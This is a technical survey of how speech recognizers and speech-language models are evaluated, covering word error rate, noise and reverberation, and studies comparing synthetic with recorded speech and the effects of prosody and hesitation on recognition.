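# Synthetic and recorded speech in the evaluation of speech models, and the effects of prosody and background noise

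## How speech models are tested, and how synthetic speech differs from recorded speech

A speech recognizer is a computer system that converts spoken language into text. Recognizers are used for captions, dictation and voice assistants. More recently, developers have built speech-language models, which are language models of the kind behind chatbots that take audio as input and answer in text or speech. Testers evaluate both in much the same way, by giving the system audio files with a known transcript or correct answer and counting its errors.

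That audio can be recorded speech, meaning a person talking or reading aloud into a microphone, or synthetic speech, which a text-to-speech (TTS) system generates from text. Many current tests use mostly synthetic speech because it is much cheaper. But the eventual users are people, and a model that handles synthetic speech well may not handle human speech equally well.

### What the models do with audio

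A sound file is a long series of numbers, often 16,000 for each second of speech. Most recognizers begin by computing a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each band of frequencies at each moment. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes Whisper, an OpenAI recognizer that researchers use widely. Whisper measures the energy in 80 bands over a window of 25 milliseconds, then moves the window forward by 10 milliseconds and measures again. One neural network, the encoder, condenses these measurements. Another, the decoder, produces the text piece by piece, and each piece depends on both the audio and the text so far.

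Because it depends on earlier text, a recognizer can fill in a blurred word from context. It can also output plausible words that nobody said. Early Whisper models tended to insert guesses at the speaker's name, because many transcripts in their training data included one.

A voice assistant has to answer speech as well as transcribe it. A cascade does this by running separate programs in sequence. In *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024), a report by the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Whisper transcribed the speech, the language model GPT-4o wrote the answer and a TTS model spoke it. The language model receives only words, so it gets no information about a doubtful tone or a child crying in the background unless the recognizer includes it in the transcript.

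An end-to-end model processes speech without first transcribing it. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the usual design into an acoustic encoder, a projector that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use, and the language model itself. Some designs represent the sound as tokens from a fixed set, and others use continuous values. Tokens take less computation but can lose acoustic detail.

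A model's design affects what a test can detect. Odd intonation or street noise can harm a cascade's answer only by changing the transcript, but it can change an end-to-end model's answer even when every word is clear.

### How a TTS system makes speech

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes a typical pipeline with an intermediate stage between text and sound. The system first works out how to pronounce the text, which includes expanding text such as "Dr." and "3/4" into words. A model then generates either a spectrogram or a string of tokens that stand for short stretches of sound. Finally, a vocoder turns the spectrogram or tokens into a waveform, the series of numbers that a loudspeaker can play.

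Prosody (the pitch, loudness, timing, stress and pausing of speech) is mainly determined in the middle stage. FastSpeech 2, a system from 2020, has separate predictors for duration, pitch and energy, so an engineer can see and change each one. Many newer systems use a language model to generate prosody. In TTSonic, built at ByteDance (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a language model generates one speech token for every 40 milliseconds of speech, choosing each from an inventory of 16,384. A 200-millisecond syllable takes five tokens, so the choice of tokens determines the timing as well as the words and intonation. Another network then converts the tokens into a spectrogram and adds the timbre of a particular voice. The vocoder runs last, after the main features of the delivery have been set.

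Usually nobody specifies those decisions. In *Dynamic Prosody Prediction in LLM-based TTS for Improving Speaker Similarity*, Mou, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that CosyVoice, a widely used design, has no explicit model of prosody, so prosody emerges from the speech tokens. Their system predicts a prosody code before each syllable, based on the syllable's duration, average energy, average pitch and pitch range. Both systems draw tokens at random from the model's probabilities, so a tester who synthesizes the same sentence twice can get different deliveries.

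The division of labor also explains why a voice clone can closely match a person's timbre but still get wrong where they would pause or which word they would stress. A voice clone is synthetic speech made to resemble a particular person, often from a few seconds of their speech, whereas a stock voice comes with the TTS system.

### Counting the errors

For recognizers the standard measure is the word error rate (WER). A program lines up the recognizer's output with the correct transcript and finds the smallest number of changes that separates them:

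WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose a person says "turn off the light in the hall" and the recognizer returns "please turn of the light in hall". It has inserted "please", substituted "of" for "off" and deleted the second "the". With three errors and seven words in the correct transcript, the WER is 43 percent. WER can exceed 100 percent because insertions count as errors. For a whole test set, testers normally divide the total number of errors by the total number of words, so long sentences count for more.

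WER gives every word equal weight, so it doesn't measure how much an error changes the meaning. Most language models could still act on the garbled command above, but if the recognizer had returned "turn on the light in the hall", the light would have stayed on, even though the WER would have been only 14 percent. WER also counts harmless differences in spelling and format as errors, so testers convert both texts to a common style before counting. Radford and colleagues found that this step alone lowered the WER on some datasets by up to half. Two published error rates are therefore comparable only if both teams converted the text in the same way.

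Recorded speech varies widely in difficulty. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) lists rough error rates for good systems around 2023 and 2024: 1.4 percent on clearly read audiobooks, 5.8 percent on telephone calls between strangers, and 25.5 percent on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. People tend to speak more slowly and clearly when they read aloud or talk to a machine than when they talk to each other. A claim that a model works on recorded speech is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of speech was used.

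When a model answers speech instead of transcribing it, WER does not apply, so testers score the answer by matching it against a correct option or having another language model grade it. A wrong answer may come from misrecognized words or from bad reasoning. To find out which, testers usually give the model the same question as text.

### Noise and rooms

Testers describe background noise by its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels (dB):

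SNR = 10 log10(speech power / noise power)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the speech has a hundred times the power of the noise. A listener notices the noise in the pauses, like a fan across the room, and follows the speech without effort. At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, roughly as in a conversation with someone close by in a busy café. The words are still clear, but the noise is always audible. At 0 dB speech and noise have equal power, as when someone talks beside a running vacuum cleaner, and a listener has to concentrate and may miss words.

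These comparisons are loose, because the kind of noise matters too. A steady hum at 0 dB interferes less with speech than two other people talking at the same level, because their voices occupy the same frequencies as the speaker's. To build a noisy test, a tester scales the noise waveform to give the desired SNR and adds it to the speech. This works equally well on synthetic and recorded speech, except that a recording already contains some noise, so its true SNR is a little lower than the labeled one.

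Rooms also blur speech by reflecting it. Reverberation time is the time a sound takes to fade by 60 dB, to a millionth of its power, after its source stops. It is around half a second in a furnished living room and several seconds in a large church. When it is long, the reverberation from one syllable overlaps the next. Testers can imitate a room by measuring how it responds to a single sharp sound and applying that response to a clean speech file.

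### Why test builders use synthetic speech

Recording people costs money, requires their consent, and is hard to arrange for languages with few available speakers. *Synthetic Twins* (Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues, 2026) gives these as the main reasons for using TTS, which can produce a test for a new subject or language from any text. Test builders can also control the wording, for example by including a rare drug name fifty times or having twenty voices say the same sentence. They already have the correct transcript, because the audio is generated from it.

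Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026) built *VoiceBench*, a test of voice assistants with 6,783 spoken items in eight tasks, most of them adapted from tests for text models. They judged it "prohibitively expensive" to record everything, so they used recordings for three tasks and Google's text-to-speech service for the other five.

| Task | Items | Content | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 636 | open-ended requests | synthetic |
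| CommonEval | 200 | open-ended questions from a public collection of recordings | recorded |
| SD-QA | 553 | factual questions in various accents | recorded |
| OBQA | 455 | multiple-choice questions | synthetic |
| MMSU | 3,074 | multiple-choice questions from many subjects | synthetic |
| BBH | 1,000 | short reasoning problems | recorded |
| IFEval | 345 | instructions that demand a particular format | synthetic |
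| AdvBench | 520 | harmful requests that a model should refuse | synthetic |

About a quarter of the items are recordings, but recorded speech determines three-eighths of the overall score because that score averages across tasks. No task in the main set uses both recorded and synthetic speech, so comparing a model's scores on the two kinds of task cannot isolate the effect of the synthesizer, because the questions differ too. Chen and colleagues defend their choice of Google's voices by noting that assistants ranked consistently across several TTS systems. That comparison includes only synthetic speech, so it is weaker support than it seems.

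Big Bench Audio consists entirely of synthetic speech, in 23 voices. Its 1,000 problems come from Big Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks for text models, with 250 in each of four categories: judging whether an argument is valid, deciding whether a series of steps leads back to the start, counting objects, and working out who is lying. Artificial Analysis compared transcriptions of the audio with the intended text and reviewed doubtful cases by hand. This guards against faulty audio but also favors clips that are easy to transcribe. The set makes up a quarter of the firm's index of speech models, according to its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*.

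A larger synthetic set, *VoiceAgentBench* (2025), has more than 6,000 spoken queries that test whether a model calls the right software tools. It covers six Indian languages, including Marathi and Malayalam. Recording speech on that scale in these languages would have been a big project.

### Four questions for a synthetic test

Suppose recognizer A gets 6 percent of words wrong on recorded speech and recognizer B gets 12 percent. On synthetic versions of the same sentences, they get 2 and 4 percent wrong. The synthetic test ranks the two models correctly but underestimates their error rates, so a company that relied on the 2 percent figure would see three times as many errors as it expected on its customers' speech.

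A recognizer might have the same error rate on synthetic and recorded speech but make its errors on different sentences. For example, it might get ten sentences wrong in the recorded set and ten different ones wrong in the synthetic set. The synthetic set would then be adequate for estimating the average error rate, but not for finding the difficult sentences in order to fix them. Its list of errors would contain false alarms, which are errors that the recognizer makes on the synthetic version of a sentence but not on the recorded one.

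A recognizer may fail on both the recorded and synthetic versions of a sentence for different reasons, which need different fixes. For example, the speaker may have mumbled a surname in the recording, while the synthesizer mispronounced it.

Tuncer and colleagues separately measure agreement on the ranking of recognizers, the size of the error and the difficulty of sentences. They also check whether a formula fitted to other recognizers can convert a synthetic error rate into a real one, as multiplying by three would in the example above. For ranking and difficulty they use rank correlation, which measures how similarly two lists order the same items. A value of 1 means identical order, 0 means no relation and −1 means complete reversal. Kendall's τ (tau) is the number of pairs the two lists order alike minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's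 ρ (rho) is an ordinary correlation between positions in the lists. Six recognizers form only 15 pairs, so a single swap of neighbors lowers τ from 1 to 0.87. A high τ is also easier to reach when the six systems are very unequal.

### Where the two kinds of speech can differ

Synthetic and recorded speech differ most obviously in their speakers. A test that uses a few stock voices covers only a few speakers, generally fluent adults with familiar accents. Sun and colleagues add that models trained to minimize average error drift toward the population average, which smooths out individual habits of pronunciation. Prosody can also differ, in ways that researchers have measured and that matter for both recognition and understanding.

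Disfluencies are hesitations, fillers, repetitions and self-corrections. People often produce them when they talk freely, but a TTS system mostly speaks the text it receives, and few test builders write "um" into a question. Wording also differs, because people do not talk the way they write. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who says "Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six," where someone typing the request would have deleted the four.

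The channel is everything between the speaker's mouth and the audio file that changes the sound, including the room, the microphone, the telephone line and the compression. Volunteers who record themselves at home use many different devices, while a synthesizer produces every file with the same clean channel unless the tester degrades it on purpose. A synthesizer can also skip or mispronounce a word, and a recognizer that correctly transcribes the resulting audio is then marked wrong.

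Any simple comparison of recorded and synthetic speech mixes several of these differences. A paired comparison, which uses the same sentences in both versions, removes the differences in wording, but the speaker, prosody and channel still change together. The choice of speakers for the recordings also matters. A volunteer reading a script uses the same words as the synthesizer and has few disfluencies, so similar results on the two are very weak evidence of how a model will handle a customer thinking aloud on the phone.

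## The first paired comparisons: spoken questions and recognizer test cases, 2017–2024

Between 2017 and 2024, several research groups gave speech systems the same sentences in recorded and synthetic form. Three groups that studied question answering found recorded speech harder, by margins of one point to more than twenty. Two groups that tested recognizers found that synthetic speech was usually harder. Much of the disagreement is due to differences in the synthesizers, speakers and recognizers the groups used.

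### A model trained on a single voice

In *Speech-Based Visual Question Answering*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2017) studied systems that answer spoken questions about pictures, such as "what food is this?" for a photo of a pizza. They took pictures and written questions from a standard dataset and turned the questions into about 200 hours of audio with Joanna, a stock voice in Amazon's Polly service.

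The two systems differed only in how they processed the question. In the cascade, the Kaldi speech recognizer transcribed the question, and a small neural network condensed the words into a list of numbers. The end-to-end model computed its list directly from the waveform. Both systems then combined this list with a similar one for the picture and picked an answer from a fixed set of common answers.

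Two graduate students, both non-native English speakers, recorded 1,000 of the questions in an office with its usual background noise. The table gives the percentage of those questions answered correctly.

| System and input | All questions | Yes/no | Counting | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, synthetic speech | 42.7 | 66.6 | 32.3 | 27.6 |
| End-to-end, recorded speech | 21.5 | 57.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
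| Cascade, written text | 53.1 | 77.7 | 41.5 | 38.3 |
| Cascade, recorded speech | 41.7 | 66.3 | 35.7 | 25.4 |

The end-to-end model's accuracy halved, and outside the yes/no questions it fell to almost zero. Its 57 percent on yes/no questions is not evidence of understanding, because a system that always answered "yes" would have scored 71 percent on a larger test set from the same source. On that larger set, Zhang and colleagues also mixed sirens, drilling and other city noise into the synthetic questions. With speech and noise at equal weight, the end-to-end model's accuracy fell from 47 to 32 percent, a smaller drop than the one caused by switching to human speakers in an office.

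The cascade lost 11 points, but the table compares its score on recorded speech with its score on written text, so the loss includes the errors that Kaldi makes on any speech. On the larger set, the cascade scored 56.7 percent from text and 54.0 percent from clean synthetic speech. If the same loss of about three points applies to the 1,000 questions, the cascade lost eight or nine points between synthetic and recorded speech. The end-to-end model lost 21.

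Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the systems' training data. The synthetic voice was monotonous and left little silence between words, whereas the students' speech had emphasis, accents and pauses. The end-to-end model had trained only on Joanna, so nothing in its training distinguished the features of a word from those of her voice. Kaldi had trained on voice assistant logs, and it removed most of the variation by converting the speech to text before passing it to the answering network. The result is therefore better evidence of the risk of training on one synthetic voice than of a weakness in end-to-end models generally. Accent, noise and prosody all changed together, so their effects cannot be separated.

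In *Mitigating Noisy Inputs for Question Answering*, Peskov, Barrow and colleagues (2019) also trained on synthetic speech and tested on human speech, but without pairing the questions. They synthesized 96,000 questions from Quizbowl, a trivia competition, and recorded ten people reading five questions. Their search-based system scored 56 percent on the recorded speech and 44 percent on the synthetic speech. The recorded questions were easier, however, as the system scored 100 percent on clean text of those five questions and 54 percent on clean text of the synthetic set. Recognition errors lowered its accuracy by 44 points on recorded speech and 10 on synthetic speech, but five questions are far too few to trust the size or direction of that gap.

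### Questions about a passage

*End-to-end Spoken Conversational Question Answering* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found a much smaller loss. Its dataset, Spoken-CoQA, consists of conversations in which someone asks a series of questions about a passage. The researchers synthesized the passages and questions with Google's text-to-speech service, transcribed the audio with CMU Sphinx, an open-source recognizer, and trained language models on the transcripts. Five native English speakers also read the test set aloud.

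The measure was F1, which measures the word overlap between the system's answer and the correct one, with 100 for a perfect match. BERT, a standard language model, scored 54.1 on synthetic speech and 53.0 on recorded speech. A version with the team's improvements scored 60.1 and 59.4.

There are three reasons not to rely on this result. You and colleagues removed questions whose answers no longer appeared in the transcript of the passage, which are the cases where recognition errors do the most damage. They suggest that human speech added noise "during training", but they had trained the model on the synthetic set. Wu, Rallabandi and colleagues (2023) reported in *HeySQuAD* that, despite their best efforts, they could not verify that the dataset existed.

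Wu and colleagues at Fidelity Investments made a far larger collection, with 76,000 human-spoken and 97,000 machine-generated questions from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Twelve native speakers of English read the human-spoken part, and the machine-generated part used a newer version of the Joanna voice. The experiments used about 49,000 questions for training and 1,002 for testing, each in written, synthetic and recorded form.

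A small recognizer trained on audiobooks had a word error rate of 27.2 percent on recordings of the test questions and 19.6 percent on synthetic versions. One question asked in what year a fire had razed the Main Building at Notre Dame. The recognizer transcribed the recorded "in what year" as "a might yet" and "at Notre Dame" as "in another name". Its only mistake on the synthetic version was "raised" for "razed", a homophone.

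Wu and colleagues examined 100 questions by hand to find the source of the extra errors. Errors in names and technical terms were about equally common in recorded and synthetic speech (31 and 29), as were errors in words that sound like another word (16 and 17). Nearly all the difference came from a mixed category of other errors, with 44 in recorded speech and 25 in synthetic speech. The team attributed these other errors to causes such as poor microphones, background noise and recognizer mistakes, but could not assign individual errors to a cause.

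They then measured how much the errors affected the answers. The table gives F1 scores for their best language model, RoBERTa-large, after training on different versions of the questions.

| Training questions | Tested on written | Tested on synthetic | Tested on recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 93.7 | 80.8 | 77.7 |
| Transcripts of synthetic speech | 93.4 | 92.5 | 89.0 |
| Transcripts of recorded speech | 92.7 | 92.1 | 89.1 |
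| Written, plus transcripts of recorded speech | 93.6 | 92.1 | 90.2 |

Scores were always two to three and a half points lower on recorded questions than on synthetic ones. However, a model trained on transcripts of synthetic speech did almost exactly as well on recorded questions as one trained on transcripts of recorded speech. This looks like the opposite of the 2017 result for the end-to-end model, but the language model here received only text. It had to learn the recognizer's typical mistakes, many of which are the same for both kinds of speech.

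Whisper, a better recognizer, removed most of the problem. Its WER on the recorded test questions was 4.7 percent, and the model trained only on written questions scored 92 with Whisper's transcripts, up from 77.7. Wu and colleagues ran Whisper only on the recorded questions, so they could not tell whether it still transcribed synthetic speech more accurately.

### Testing recognizers against one another

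Software engineers instead wanted to use synthetic speech to find large numbers of sentences that a recognizer gets wrong, without paying anyone to record or transcribe speech. But when a recognizer fails on a synthetic clip, the synthesizer may be at fault.

*CrossASR* (Asyrofi, Thung and colleagues, 2020) addressed this with differential testing, which gives the same input to several programs built for the same job and looks for disagreement. The tool synthesizes a sentence and sends the audio to several recognizers. If the recognizer under test returns the right text, it passes. If it returns the wrong text while at least one other recognizer gets every word right, the tool records a failure, since the audio was evidently clear enough to transcribe. If all the recognizers are wrong, the tool sets the case aside as indeterminable. To save time, a text classifier learns from earlier rounds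 which sentences are likely to produce failures, and the tool tries those first.

With four recognizers and 20,000 sentences from the European Parliament, the tool found 13,572 failures using Google's voice but only 1,064 using Espeak, an old, robotic-sounding synthesizer. Espeak's count was lower because all four recognizers tended to mistranscribe its speech, and the rule discarded such cases. The count also depends on which recognizers are used. When *CrossASR++* (Asyrofi, Yang and Lo, 2021) added a fifth, the number of failures found in DeepSpeech rose from 319 to 399, although DeepSpeech itself had not changed.

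The CrossASR team listened to a sample of failures and judged 97 percent of them genuine, meaning that a person could understand the audio and the recognizer could not. But a recognizer that fails on an intelligible synthetic clip may still recognize the same sentence when a person says it. In a follow-up, *Can Differential Testing Improve Automatic Speech Recognition Systems?*, Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues trained DeepSpeech further on synthetic test cases and reduced its WER from 8.0 to 4.3 percent. They measured this on other clips from the same synthesizer, so the improvement may be specific to that voice and not extend to human speech.

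### False alarms

Lau, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Speech Test Cases with Text-to-Speech?*, compared synthetic speech with human recordings of the same text. The recordings came from two collections of books read aloud: 9,925 from LJ Speech, which has a single reader, and 12,000 from LibriSpeech, which has many. They synthesized the text of these recordings with four TTS systems and ran both the recordings and the synthetic speech through five recognizers.

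Recorded speech was much easier for the recognizers than synthetic speech, unlike in the question-answering studies. The average WER for LJ Speech was 10.2 percent on recorded speech and 25.4 percent on synthetic speech, and for LibriSpeech it was 9.9 and 28.2 percent. The exception was Vosk, a lightweight recognizer for portable devices, which did worse on the LibriSpeech recordings than on some of the synthetic versions.

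Lau and colleagues then counted false alarms. A test case was a false alarm if the recognizer transcribed the recording correctly but failed on the synthetic version, and at least one other recognizer also failed on the synthetic version. Their main result is a false-alarm rate of 21 to 34 percent, depending on the recognizer. That range excludes Vosk, which had a rate of 13 percent but failed on so many recordings that few of its test cases could qualify as false alarms.

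The range is a share of all synthetic test cases, including those that the recognizer got right. A developer working through a list of failures wants to know what share of them are false alarms, and that share must be higher. But CrossASR would have discarded some of these cases before the developer saw them. It discards a clip when every recognizer fails, whereas Lau and colleagues treat failure by a second recognizer as confirmation of a false alarm. CrossASR's false-alarm rate could therefore be higher or lower than their figures.

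The choice of synthesizer made a large difference, as the table shows. Five team members rated ten clips from each system from 1 to 5. The false-alarm rates cover both collections and all five recognizers. The last column gives results from a repeat of the experiment that used parliamentary sentences and did not include GlowTTS.

| TTS system | Quality rating (Lau and colleagues) | False alarms, % of all cases (Lau and colleagues) | Failures found (CrossASR) |
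|---|---|---|---|
| Espeak | 1.6 | 32 | 1,064 |
| Festival | 2.2 | 28 | 5,911 |
| GlowTTS | 4.6 | 24 | – |
| Google | 4.6 | 17 | 13,572 |

Voices that listeners rated higher generally produced fewer false alarms, but the ratings did not fully predict the results. Listeners scored GlowTTS and Google equally, yet GlowTTS produced over 40 percent more false alarms. The fact that a voice sounds natural therefore does not show that recognizers will process it like human speech.

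On LJ Speech, the recognizer Wav2vec2 had nearly the same WER with Google's voice (8.0 percent) as with the human reader (7.8 percent). It still produced 850 false alarms in 9,925 sentences, because many of the errors fell on different sentences.

The team listened to 500 false alarms and found mostly unclear pronunciation. Synthesizers swallowed the "r" in "officers" and the ending of "asked", and reduced "as" until it sounded like "is". They also pronounced some names, such as "Marley", differently from the reader. The team also blamed sound-alike words such as "toll" and "tole", but these cannot fully explain the false alarms, because the recognizer had spelled the same word correctly from the recording.

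Lau and colleagues also built a classifier to filter out likely false alarms, using a small neural network that receives only the text of a sentence. They had run each sentence through 20 combinations of synthesizer and recognizer, and they labeled it risky if more than 10 of them produced a false alarm. Of 21,925 sentences, 4,769 were risky. On the 30 percent held back for testing, 98.3 percent of the sentences the classifier flagged were risky, and it flagged 96.4 percent of the risky ones.

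Those numbers are high for a program that has no access to the sound, but the task is narrow. The classifier predicts whether a sentence causes trouble for most of these particular systems, and the team itself rated half of the synthesizers as poor. The test sentences came from the same two collections as the training sentences. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may work less well elsewhere, and a tester using a newer synthetic voice would need new recordings to find out. Tuncer and colleagues counted false alarms again in 2026, on Turkish speech.

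### Rankings in 22 languages

A synthetic test with inflated error rates could still rank recognizers correctly. In *2M-BELEBELE*, Costa-jussà, Yu and colleagues at Meta (2024) checked this before building a spoken version of a reading test in 74 languages, to find out whether they could synthesize the audio. They used Meta's MMS text-to-speech system to make a synthetic copy of FLEURS, a multilingual set of recorded sentences, and compared Whisper, SeamlessM4T and the MMS recognizer on both versions.

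The comparison covers 22 languages. Synthetic speech gave the higher WER in 59 of the 66 combinations of language and recognizer. In English, for example, Whisper's WER rose from 4.5 to 9.8 percent. Costa-jussà and colleagues would accept higher WERs if they rose proportionally for all three recognizers, but the increases were not proportional. The ranking of the recognizers changed in the nine languages below, where each cell gives the WER on recorded speech and then on synthetic speech.

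| Language | Whisper | SeamlessM4T | MMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 6.7 → 16.4 | 8.2 → 13.2 | 10.3 → 21.8 |
| Finnish | 12.5 → 18.9 | 20.1 → 20.8 | 13.1 → 18.4 |
| French | 6.7 → 11.3 | 9.5 → 10.8 | 12.4 → 16.6 |
| Hindi | 33.5 → 28.7 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 11.1 → 18.3 |
| Indonesian | 8.7 → 14.2 | 12.1 → 12.8 | 13.2 → 21.9 |
| Polish | 8.1 → 13.3 | 13.0 → 14.7 | 11.6 → 18.1 |
| Portuguese | 4.1 → 6.9 | 9.0 → 8.0 | 8.7 → 10.4 |
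| Romanian | 13.5 → 25.4 | 12.6 → 11.7 | 12.0 → 15.4 |
| Spanish | 3.4 → 10.0 | 6.3 → 9.1 | 6.4 → 10.8 |

Costa-jussà and colleagues count Swahili as a tenth language in which the order of the models changed, but SeamlessM4T and MMS tie there on synthetic speech. The order stayed the same in the other 12 languages, including English, German, Russian and Korean.

Seven of the nine changes put a different recognizer in first place. Chance could explain the changes in Finnish and French, where half a point separates the top two recognizers on synthetic speech. It is a less likely explanation in Spanish, where Whisper made about half as many errors as SeamlessM4T on recorded speech but more on synthetic speech. SeamlessM4T's error rate changed the least in all nine languages, and in eight of them it overtook a competitor. These voices therefore seem to favor SeamlessM4T, which is worse for a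 benchmark than random variation because adding more sentences would not correct it. The MMS recognizer did not benefit from coming from the same project as the synthesizer.

Costa-jussà and colleagues concluded that synthetic speech was not reliable enough for evaluation, even in widely studied languages, and paid native speakers to record the test. Their evidence came from one synthesizer and covered only transcription. They did not test whether synthetic passages would have changed scores on the reading questions.

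### Why the results disagree

Synthesizer quality clearly mattered within the false-alarm study by Lau and colleagues, but it does not explain why synthetic speech was easier to recognize than recorded speech in HeySQuAD and harder in their study. The synthetic error rates are fairly close, at about 20 percent in HeySQuAD and 25 to 28 percent in the false-alarm study, while the recorded error rates are about 30 and 10 percent, respectively. This suggests that differences between the recordings mattered more than differences between the synthesizers, although the comparison is rough because the recognizers and sentences also differed.

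Lau and colleagues started with 13,100 recorded clips from LJ Speech and dropped nearly a quarter of them, some because the audio was unclear or did not match the transcript. They kept unclear synthetic clips, which then appeared among the false alarms, so the selection favored recorded speech. In HeySQuAD, twelve people read an average of more than 6,000 questions each, and the recordings were uneven. Even Whisper had a word error rate of 10.9 percent on the training recordings, more than twice its rate on the test recordings.

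Training data had a similar effect. Many of the recognizers that Lau and colleagues tested were trained on LibriSpeech, so some of the recordings may have been familiar to them. Familiarity cannot fully explain the gap, which was almost as large on LJ Speech, a dataset they were not trained on. But LJ Speech is also a volunteer reading books aloud, and training on audiobooks prepares a recognizer well for it. The HeySQuAD recognizer was also trained on LibriSpeech. The recorded questions in HeySQuAD were less like that training data than an audiobook is, and perhaps less like it than Joanna's even delivery. The end-to-end model of 2017 is the extreme case because it was trained only on Joanna.

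No team varied all three factors separately, so how much each one mattered remains a matter of judgment. In all the studies, speakers read prepared text from a book, a question sheet or a trivia packet, and no team looked separately at children, whom the later WildASR test includes. A different synthesizer or recognizer would not fix these limitations.

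## How pitch, speaking rate, stress and hesitation affect recognition and understanding

The paired comparisons cannot show how much prosody matters on its own. One way to study this is to look for what the misrecognized words in recordings of people have in common, but this yields only correlations, because someone who speaks fast may also slur. Keeping the words the same and changing the delivery gives better evidence of cause and effect, but usually requires an actor or synthetic speech.

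### Which words recognizers get wrong

In *Which words are hard to recognize?*, Goldwater, Jurafsky and Manning (2010) analyzed the word-by-word errors of two speech recognizers on 72 telephone conversations, with 144 speakers and about 76,000 words. The recordings came from a 2003 evaluation by the US standards agency NIST. The recognizers were among the best of the time. The one from SRI and its partners had a word error rate of 18.8 percent, and the one from Cambridge University had a rate of 17.0 percent.

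WER describes a whole test set, so the team defined an individual word error rate (IWER) for each word in the correct transcript:

IWER = deletion + substitution + α × insertions

The first term is 1 if the recognizer dropped the word, and the second is 1 if it replaced the word. Otherwise they are 0. An inserted word has no counterpart in the transcript, so it is counted against the words on either side of it. The team chose α (0.58 for one recognizer and 0.67 for the other) so that the average over all words equals the ordinary WER.

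Some hesitations hurt recognition far more than others. The SRI recognizer got 18 percent of words wrong on average, but 32 percent of words just before a fragment (a word broken off midway, such as "redistr-"). When a speaker repeated a word, the error rate was 28 percent for the early attempts and 13 percent for the last one. Words next to an "um" or "uh" had about the average error rate.

These raw figures can mislead. People draw out the words near an "um", and recognizers do better on drawn-out words, so one effect can hide the other. Goldwater and colleagues therefore fitted a single model with all the features at once:

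log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + speaker + word

Here p is the probability that the recognizer gets a word wrong, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of an error. Each x is a feature such as pitch or duration, and each b is that feature's effect when the others stay the same. The last two terms account for speakers and words that are hard to recognize for reasons the features do not cover. The model also allows curved effects, so very low and very high values can both raise the odds of an error.

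In this model, words before an "um" did have more errors. The worst hesitations multiplied the odds of an error by 3.7, which would raise an 18 percent chance of error to 45 percent. The adjustment also removed most of the difference in error rate between men and women. Men had the higher rate, apparently because they hesitated more and spoke shorter words.

Prosody explained more of the errors than any other group of features. Word duration affected errors far more than speaking rate did. Recognition was best for words somewhat longer than average and declined for extremely long ones. Pitch and loudness had little effect within their common ranges, but errors rose when the pitch was very high or the speech very quiet.

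Who was speaking mattered almost as much as prosody, even after the model accounted for the other factors. The two recognizers also tended to make more errors on the same speakers, with a correlation of 0.92 between their per-speaker error rates. A synthetic test with three or four stock voices leaves out most of this variation between speakers.

### Whether modern recognizers show the same pattern

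The recognizers of 2003 and 2004 combined separate models of sounds, pronunciations and word sequences. Whisper and its successors learn the whole task in one network, so they may not have the same weaknesses.

Wormald and Harrington (2026), in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, tested CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper built to transcribe hesitations. They used five minutes of free conversation from each of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, recorded in a quiet room. WER averaged 9.9 percent but ranged from 3 to 32 percent across speakers.

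CrisperWhisper correctly transcribed 93 percent of "um"s and "uh"s, 73 to 78 percent of repeated or interrupted phrases, and 30 to 56 percent of word-level hesitations, such as broken-off words and repeated syllables. Goldwater and colleagues also found that broken-off words were harder to recognize than "um"s and "uh"s, but the gap was much smaller. The SRI recognizer's error rate was 21 percent on broken-off words and 16 percent on "um"s and "uh"s, though the scoring did not count omissions of either as errors. The man who hesitated most, 111 times in five minutes, had an ordinary number of errors because he mostly said "um".

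Speaking rate alone did not predict errors. The two men with the most errors were the only two who averaged at least six syllables per second, but the man with the fewest errors was nearly as fast, at 5.7. Wormald and Harrington attribute the difference to how precisely the men articulated. The study had 13 speakers and no regression, so this is only a plausible reading of individual cases.

*Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) used regression to test which features of speech predicted recognition errors. Eighty-three older adults, 25 of them with dementia, read commands such as "Alexa, what time is it?", and two sizes of Whisper transcribed them. Errors were more common when speech was quieter, contained less pausing, or fluctuated more in loudness from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next, which makes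 a voice sound hoarse. Neither average pitch nor pitch variation significantly predicted errors. Slow speech reduced the small model's accuracy more than the medium model's.

All of these effects were small. A change of one standard deviation in any of the three features was associated with a change of one or two points in WER, whereas speakers with dementia had a WER 14 points higher than healthy speakers after adjustment for age and other background factors. Other factors must explain most of the difficulty in recognizing their speech.

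The newer results therefore agree with the older ones on broken-off words and quiet speech but not on pitch, and the effect of speaking rate remains unclear. Neither study repeats the word-by-word analysis on telephone calls, so the disagreement over pitch could be due to differences in speakers and task as easily as to better recognizers.

In a small experiment, *You Sound a Little Tense* (2025) used a TTS system to change the timing of 72 phrases containing easily confused words (pairs like "sheep" and "ship", which differ in one vowel). Slowing the whole phrase lowered Whisper's errors on those words, but error rates for all versions stayed within 3 percent of each other. The kind of error changed more. With the unmodified voice, 71 percent of the errors on the target words were swaps with the other word in the pair, compared with less than 37 percent for any of the modified versions.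 The researchers concluded that Whisper does not use vowel length the way human listeners do. Tuncer and colleagues also consider speaking rate in their Turkish comparison.

### How far synthetic prosody is from human prosody

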